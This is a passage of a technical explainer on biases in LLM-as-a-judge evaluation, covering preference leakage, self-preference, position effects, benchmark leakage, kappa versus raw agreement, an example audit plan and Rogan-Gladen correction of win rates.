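A judge can therefore favour its student without identifying the student's responses, as long as they are written in a way the judge prefers. To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the responses to remove one kind of feature at a time. They replaced one of the judges, Gemini 1.5, with Gemini 2.0 because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

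| Responses | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style and format contribute to the effect, but at least half of it remained after each change. Some of the reduction may also come from the rewriting itself, since Qwen rewrote every response. A control in which Qwen rewrote the text without targeting any feature would have helped separate the effect of rewriting from that of style and format.

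### Is the judge right to prefer its relatives?

A high win rate for a related student is not enough to show bias, because a strong generator should produce a good student and a good judge should recognise that. The preference leakage score partly answers this objection, because both judges compare the same two students. If the judges differed only in how well they detected the better student, neither should give the worse one more than half of the wins. In the AlpacaEval example, the two judges favoured opposite students, so at least one must have been influenced by something other than a shared standard of quality. On open-ended questions, that could be a defensible difference in taste.

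As an outside standard, Li and colleagues used the majority vote of three people who compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to that vote, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The annotators agreed 78.6% of the time. With only 100 questions, a win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the three judges is uncertain.

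A second test used existing human-labelled comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. It measured the gap between two error rates:

error gap = share of the other answer's wins that the judge gave to the favoured answer − share of the favoured answer's wins that the judge gave to the other

If a judge disagreed with people on 30 of 100 pairs where they preferred the other answer, and on 12 of 100 where they preferred the favoured answer, the gap would be 18 percentage points. The gap should be near zero for a judge that favoured relatives only because their answers were better. GPT-4's gap was 17.8 points.

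This is the best evidence in the study against the objection, but the paper's main text and appendix describe the data differently. The main text says one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. The appendix says the other answer came from GPT-4 itself, in which case the test would measure self-preference. A general preference for longer answers could also produce a gap if the favoured model writes more.

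Warning the judge about bias left the gap at 18.3, and paraphrasing left it at 18.7. Asking for reasoning first lowered it to 15.6, while a single correction for the judge's average bias raised it to 20.7. Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias on similar held-out comparisons and adjusts the verdicts accordingly, reduced the gap the most, to 7.3. The judge's errors were then more evenly balanced, but the study does not report whether it made fewer overall.

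To measure self-preference, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality, so that a high score for a good answer does not count as bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this isn't enough, because a judge that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and will then sometimes vote for its own mistake by chance.

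The control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% of being the better one. It gave other models' wrong answers 42.7%, so only the 19.3-point difference counts as self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5%, just 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. For subjective tasks, the reference labels came from other language models, which may have their own biases.

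Researchers could use the same control to test for preference leakage, by comparing a judge's errors in favour of its student's answers with its errors in favour of equally poor answers from an unrelated model.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested self-preference without writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated all the sets without knowing who had chosen them. Self-preference was about zero after controlling for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings to just two adjacent scores. But labelling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had chosen it. Evaluators should therefore hide authorship,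 but this won't prevent preference leakage, because the student's style is still visible in the text.

### Results with newer models

Studies from 2026 have found mixed and often small effects, though most tested whether judges favor their own or their family's outputs instead of training students on a judge's text. *CSWBench* (2026), a creative writing benchmark, is closest to the human-labelled comparison. It measured how far GPT-5.6 Sol's scores exceeded human ratings. In the one comparison that showed a bias, the excess was 0.45 points larger for the judge's own outputs than for other families', and 0.52 points larger for outputs by other GPT models. The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so excluding only the judge's scores for its own outputs would have left much of the bias in place. However, excluding GPT scores for GPT models did not change the ranking.

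*CoEval* (2026) likewise found that dropping judges from the graded model's own vendor changed no rankings and moved scores by at most 0.016. Its panel already included judges from several vendors, which limits the influence of any one judge. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a test of judges for AI agents, one judge was 9.1 points more accurate on its own agents' work than on other agents' work, while two others were 0.6 and 15.7 points less accurate. These differences mostly matched differences in how difficult the material was.

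DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested whether a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's output. They trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. They reasoned that any such preference would raise Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew. The difference between the two judges' correctness scores rose by 0.109 for Qwen but fell by 0.053 for Granite. No measure showed the expected change for both models.

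This is weak evidence against preference leakage, because even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, all from Claude. If the students had already learned Claude's style from those, more examples would have added little. A student trained on another model's answers would have made a better comparison. Every judge was also given Claude's answer as a reference when scoring correctness and completeness, which could favour Claude-like answers regardless of the judge.

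### Checking for a related judge

The simplest check is to grade the same answers again with a judge from an unrelated model family and see whether the student's advantage shrinks. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used three judges from three companies, none related to the student or its teacher. The researchers did not show the judges the teacher's answer, because comparing against it would reward imitation, and they trusted a finding only if it held with each judge separately.

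The same precaution applies when a judge supplies the training signal. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank children's stories using scores from Llama 3.1 8B and reserved Yi-1.5-9B for the final evaluation. They did not measure how much higher the scores would have been if the same judge had done both.

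Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, examined 18 models from six families and looked for pairs that failed the same questions more often than their separate error rates would predict. They found such pairs across families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stronger this link between a judge and a model, the more often the judge's approval of that model's answers was mistaken (a rank correlation of about 0.5).

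Part of that correlation may come from differences in the models' ability. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If a model is 80% accurate, 95% of its accepted answers will be right, but if it is 50% accurate, only 82% will be. The judge would appear to overrate the weaker model even though it treats both alike. Adjusting a panel's votes for these links also added little. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority to 88.1% when each judge's vote was weighted by its accuracy, and to 88.2% when the weights also took the links into account.

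Checking the judge against human labels on a sample doesn't require knowing which models are related, but the sample has to be fairly large. With 100 human-labelled wins on each side, the error gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is small enough to confirm a gap of 17.8 points but not one of 7.3. People also disagree about open-ended answers, and they may like the same polished style that the judge does.

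Records of where the training data came from can reveal a relation before anyone runs a test, but most developers do not publish them. The name of a dataset may not be enough, since UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from many models. The records would need to go back more than one generation, because nearly the full effect appeared in a student's student in the inheritance experiments. Even complete records cannot show how large the effect is. Llama 3.3's students learned entirely from its answers, yet its scores when paired with GPT-4o were close to zero.

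## Which check finds which error, and how pipelines combine them

No single check finds every error an evaluator can make. The table below shows which of six checks can find each of six errors. Template fit means the evaluator has learned a test's recipe or format instead of the skill the test measures. New human labels are people's verdicts on new pairs of answers, which the evaluator also judges. "Yes" means the check can find the error and distinguish it from the others. "Partly" means the error affects the check's result, but the check may miss it or fail to distinguish it from something else.

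| Error | Repeats | Swap test | Overlap search | Perturbation | Unrelated judge | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Order effect | No | Yes, with repeats | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Overlap | No | No | Yes, if the data are open | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Template fit | No | Only if the template is a position | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
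| Related judge | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Plain inaccuracy | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

### Why so many cells say "partly"

Running the same test several times reveals only noise. It can miss order effects and data leakage, because a judge that favours one position or has memorised a verdict can give the same answer every time. Scalar reward models also need repeated runs. According to Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a user of the RewardBench software reported varying results for one reward model on the same dataset.

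A swap test gives some information about a judge's accuracy. If exactly one answer in each pair is right, every flip includes one wrong verdict, so a flip rate of 30% means an error rate of at least 15% across the two orders. Feng and colleagues also found that more consistent judges tended to be more accurate. Across 13 judges, consistency had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the adversarial part of LLMBar and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. A team could therefore use swaps to shortlist judges before anyone labels an answer. The second correlation may be somewhat inflated, because many of the study's questions came from RewardBench 2, though with new answers.

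Overlap between a benchmark and a judge's training data can hide an order effect, because the judge can pick a memorised winner in either slot. Suppose a judge has memorised 40% of a benchmark's pairs and never flips on those, but flips on 30% of the others. The measured flip rate is 0.6 × 30% = 18%, but a user with new questions will see 30%. Teams should therefore measure order effects on pairs the judge cannot have seen in training.

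An overlap search finds a template only when the template has fixed wording. It would match JudgeBench's instruction to repeat the final letter five times, but not a shared recipe such as pairing a refusal with a harmful reply. Perturbation has a similar limit, because the result depends on which part of the item the tester changes. Perturbation can also reveal part of a judge's preference for related models, since rewriting the student models' answers to remove their style reduced preference leakage in the previous section's experiments.

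Two judges can agree because they share a flaw. If each picks the first slot 88% of the time regardless of the answers, they will agree on 79% of pairs shown in the same order, so each judge needs its own randomised positions. An unrelated judge is also a weak check for overlap between training data and the benchmark, because the developers of both judges may have trained on the same public benchmark.

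New human labels measure how often the judge is wrong, but they are less useful for finding the cause. A lower score on new items than on a public test could mean leakage or harder items. If the new items keep the old format, a judge that relies on a template will still do well. If the team randomises and records the answers' positions, it can look for an order effect by comparing the judge's accuracy when the answer people preferred came first and when it came second. But if the judge favours the first position on some questions and the second on others, the effects would cancel out in this comparison.

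The comparison with people also has to be fair. Pooling several raters' labels removes some of their individual noise, so a judge can agree better with the pool than two people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) includes an example with commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. On messages that explained the reason for a change poorly, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while agreement between individual raters was 0.40. But agreement between one rater and the pooled ratings of the others was 0.57, which was not significantly different statistically from GPT-4's 0.63.

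### When the right answer always comes first

The layout of the data can combine an order effect with a template. Norman and colleagues report that the standard loading code for LLM judges keeps RewardBench's original order, which always puts the better answer first. The correct label is then "A" on all 2,981 items, so a judge's accuracy equals the share of its verdicts that pick the first answer.

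Kappa fails here in a different way. Suppose a judge answers "A" on 90% of the items, which gives an observed agreement of 0.90. The chance that the judge and the label both say "A" is 0.90 × 1, and the chance that both say "B" is 0.10 × 0, so chance agreement is also 0.90 and kappa is zero. The same happens with any other share, so good and bad judges all get a kappa of zero. (For a judge that always answers "A", the formula gives 0/0, which Norman and colleagues also treat as zero.)

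Norman and colleagues predicted that no judge would exceed a kappa of 0.05 on RewardBench. They then randomised the order of the responses separately for each pair, as the benchmark's official script for LLM judges does. Kappas then ranged from 0.616 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.898 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problem had been in the loading code, and the pairs were usable.

A fixed layout can also reverse a ranking. Take two invented judges:

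| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the better answer is first | 95% | 88% |
| Correct when the better answer is second | 65% | 86% |
| Score if the better answer is always first | 95% | 88% |
| Score with random positions | 80% | 87% |

The fixed layout inflates a judge's score by half the difference between its first two rows, which is 15 points for Judge 1 and 1 point for Judge 2.

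The damage is greater if the training data have the same layout. Training a judge on pairs that always put the chosen answer first teaches it to pick the first answer. Scalar reward models cannot learn this shortcut, but a judge that has learned it could score 100% on a test with the same layout and 50% on a shuffled one. A swap test would find the fault, since every pair would be a primacy flip, but an overlap search would find nothing, because the training and test pairs need not share any text.

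### A five-step protocol with no leakage check

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone deploys an LLM judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report how far the first-slot share is from one half.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with response caching switched off so that it cannot return a stored verdict.
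4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with factual labels.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol covers noise and systematic slot preferences, and its last step catches judges that are stable but biased. The protocol's measure of bias misses flips that are split evenly between the slots, so a team should also report the flip rate.

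None of the five steps checks for leakage. All three benchmarks in the study are public, and most of the 21 judges came out after them, so the steps can't show whether a judge's high score on JudgeBench came from ability or from training on its questions.

Leakage should raise a judge's rank on the leaked benchmark, so a large change in rank between two benchmarks is a reason to look for it. But the change is weak evidence by itself, because rankings also change for other reasons. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranks 17th and 5th. The two benchmarks test different things, and small differences in score can change the rankings a lot. On MT-Bench, the 5th and 15th judges are only 3 points of kappa apart, so a difference that small can move a judge ten places.

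### Chance explains little of the MT-Bench gap

Gemini 3.1 Pro's large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, mentioned earlier, is typical. The gap was 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges, and Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement. Rearranging the formula for kappa tests that claim:

agreement − kappa = chance × (1 − agreement) / (1 − chance)

If chance agreement is one third, kappa should be lower than the agreement rate by half the disagreement rate. For agreement of 85%, that means a gap of 7.5 points and a kappa of about 0.78, not the reported 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 0.71, and so one label would have to be far more common than the others.

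The next table applies the formula to the average judge on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Chance agreement | Average raw agreement | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 1/3 | 83.1% | 8.5 points | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 1/2 | 79.1% | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 1/2 | 91.2% | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |

Chance agreement explains most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on JudgeBench and RewardBench, where every pair has a better answer. On MT-Bench, it leaves 30 points of the gap unexplained, probably because of ties. Norman and colleagues excluded ties from raw agreement but apparently included them in kappa, since they describe kappa in terms of three labels (A, B and tie).

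Zheng and colleagues' original figures for GPT-4 support this, with 85% agreement when ties are excluded and 66% when they are included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly what Norman and colleagues report for judges with about 85% raw agreement. Including ties accounts for 19 of the 36 points between 85% and 0.49, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17. The exact split depends on how often a judge declares a tie, but ties probably account for about half of the gap.

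The same mixture may have affected *Rating Roulette* (2025). It reports human agreement on MT-Bench as an accuracy of 0.827 but a Krippendorff's alpha (another statistic that corrects for chance) of only 0.478, and attributes the difference to chance. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) reports the same agreement as 81.5% without ties and 65% with them. Correcting the 65% for chance gives 0.475, close to the alpha, so the accuracy probably excludes ties and the alpha probably includes them.

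Agreement also drops sharply on other tests when ties are included. On SeaBench, a set of questions in Southeast Asian languages, GPT-4o agreed with people on 91.3% of votes without ties and 64.9% with them. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, found 72.4% agreement on pairs where people had a preference. With ties included, agreement was 51% to 53% and kappa was 0.25 to 0.28. Without ties, kappa would be about 0.45 if chance agreement were 50%.

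On MT-Bench, the judge usually shares people's preference when they have one, but judges and people often disagree about which answers are equally good. A judge can therefore have a low kappa and still pick winners well. A team that cares only about winners can leave out ties, as long as it calculates both statistics on the same pairs.

On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). This is hard to explain if both statistics cover the same items and the two labels are about equally common. The raw figures may leave out items on which a judge gave no usable verdict.

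### Three pipelines from 2025 and 2026

Published pipelines tend to use only some of these checks. RewardBench, a leaderboard run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), focuses on leakage, using the unreleased prompts and the flags on models with overlapping training data described earlier. It protects less well against order effects. The official script for pairwise judges randomises the positions, which stops a judge from gaining by always picking one slot but does not measure its flip rate. Under Ai2's instructions for the 2025 version, an LLM judge compares all four answers at once by default, but can rate them separately instead. A single comparison cannot show whether the judge would have chosen the same answer in another order.

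NVIDIA's technical report on its *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* models describes both the overlap search discussed earlier and the use of an LLM judge to select training data. Gemma-4-31B-it translated English documents into twelve Indian languages, then scored each translation from 0 to 100 against its source. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75, and the model rewrote and rechecked the rest. This process produced about 2.5 trillion tokens, so even a small bias in the judge could affect a lot of text.

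NVIDIA warns that a model may favour its own translations when it also judges them. For ten further languages, a different model, Bodhan-MT, translated and Gemma only judged. People reviewed samples of the twelve-language data to improve the prompts and checks. Pointwise scoring rules out an order effect between two answers, but the description of this stage mentions no repeated scoring and no unrelated judge for the twelve main languages.

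*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives broader, official guidance. It comes from the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which is made up of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, running several trials per item and considering more than one judge. To limit contamination, evaluators can keep the questions or answers private. They should also save the judge's logs and keep the items used for tuning prompts separate from those used for the final result.

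The guidance includes a general instruction to check the grader for bias but does not mention the swap test, possibly because it mostly concerns scoring single answers, where there is no second answer to swap. But as an earlier section showed, the order of the scores or criteria in a rubric can still affect a judge that scores single answers.

NAAIMES builds partly on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST also runs tests on data that developers cannot access. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a programme announced in July 2026 uses such data to reduce contamination, starting with models that process both images and text. Keeping test data secret protects against overlap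 with training data, but not against order effects or bias from a related judge.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new chatbot, X, gives better answers than its current one, Y. It has collected user questions newer than the judge's training data. Before making any model calls, it writes down the following plan. The limits are examples, since no agreed standards exist, and a team with more at stake might choose stricter ones.

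| Step | Judge calls | Stop and fix the problem if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace how the judge, X and Y are related | 0 | The judge comes from the same family as X or Y, or wrote training data for either |
| 2. Try 20 pairs in both orders | 40 | The software misreads a verdict or credits the wrong answer |
| 3. Swap 400 new pairs | 800 | The flip rate is above 25% |
| 4. Repeat 100 of those pairs in both orders | 200 | More than 15% of verdicts change |
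| 5. Have three people label the 400 pairs | 0 | The judge's error rates are too high to correct |
| 6. Run an unrelated judge on the 400 pairs in both orders | 800 | X's win rate changes by more than 8 points |
| 7. Judge 2,000 other pairs once, in random order | 2,000 | No early stopping |

The plan takes 3,840 judge calls and 1,200 human labels. The free and cheap steps come first because they can rule out a judge before the team pays for labels. If the team changes the prompt or the judge after step 3, it has to draw 400 new pairs. Otherwise it would be fitting the prompt to the same pairs it later uses to measure the judge's accuracy.

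In this invented case, the judge flips on 64 of the 400 pairs (16%), with 44 primacy and 20 recency flips. It changes 8% of its verdicts on identical repeats. The 8-point excess has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the judge probably has a modest order effect. Randomising the positions is enough because the team needs only an average win rate.

The three labellers must choose a winner, and the majority prefers X on 233 pairs and Y on 167. The judge wrongly picks X on 25% of the pairs that Y won, but wrongly picks Y on only 15% of those that X won. This difference of 10 points has a margin of error of about 8 points, which suggests that the judge leans towards X. The cause could be longer answers from X or an undisclosed relation between X and the judge. The unrelated judge gives X a win rate 3 points lower than the first judge does, but with 400 pairs that difference is too small to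 distinguish from chance.

In the final run, X wins 1,200 of the 2,000 comparisons, or 60%. The team set the number of comparisons in advance because adding pairs until the result looks convincing makes a false positive more likely. The team must still correct the 60% for the judge's known errors.

### Correcting a win rate for judge error

Let q be the observed win rate. Sensitivity, se, is the share of X's true wins that the judge gives to X, and specificity, sp, is the share of Y's true wins that it gives to Y. Here the "true" winner is the one that people prefer. The observed wins include correct verdicts for X and mistaken verdicts against Y:

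q = true rate × se + (1 − true rate) × (1 − sp)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

With q = 0.60, se = 0.85 and sp = 0.75, the result is 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.583. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to LLM judges.

The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. At these error rates, they cancel exactly when the true win rate is 62.5%. The correction is much larger further from that point, where an observed 75% becomes 83% and an observed 40% becomes 25%. In the audit, se and sp have to be averaged over both orders because the final run uses random positions. If X always came first in the final run, the judge's preference for the first slot would change both rates.

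The uncertainty grows much more than the estimate changes. Treating the 2,000 verdicts as correct would give 60% with a margin of about 2 points. Lee and colleagues' formula also includes the uncertainty in se and sp:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here t is the corrected rate, n is the number of pairs in the final run, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled pairs in which people chose Y and X, respectively. With the audit's numbers, the margin is 7.3 points, so the corrected result runs from 51% to 66%. X is probably better, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the raw 60%.

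The human labels alone would give a more precise estimate. People preferred X on 233 of 400 pairs, which is also 58%, with a margin of error of only 4.8 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than using the same labels directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

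Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a version that starts with the human win rate on the labelled pairs, then adds a fraction of the judge's win rate on the final pairs minus its win rate on the labelled pairs. With the best fraction, about one half here, the margin falls to 4.0 points. The method requires the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the same comparison, as they are in this audit. The Rogan-Gladen correction also works for a sample in which X wins more or less often, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

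Both methods become less useful as the judge gets worse, and the Rogan-Gladen correction can break down because it divides by se + sp − 1. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-service agents that caught only about 20% of the problem patterns. If such a judge flags 1% of conversations and never raises a false alarm, the corrected rate is 5%. If it wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, the corrected rate is zero. If it flags nothing, its verdicts cannot put an upper limit on the true rate.

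A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

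Leakage in the calibration sample, the labelled pairs used to estimate se and sp, causes a similar failure. Lee and colleagues assume the judge has the same error rates on these pairs as in the final run. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the two samples are independent, which shared prompts could violate. If the team had calibrated on a public benchmark the judge had seen in training, the judge would have looked more accurate than it is on new questions.

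Suppose leakage raised the estimates to se = 0.95 and sp = 0.90. The corrected win rate would be 0.50 / 0.85 = 0.588, close to the right value of 0.583, but the margin would shrink from 7.3 points to 3.9. The error would be larger for an observed win rate of 40%, where the correction would give 35% instead of 25%. If the judge had memorised every calibration verdict, both rates would be 1 and the formula would return the raw win rate, with no sign that anything was wrong.
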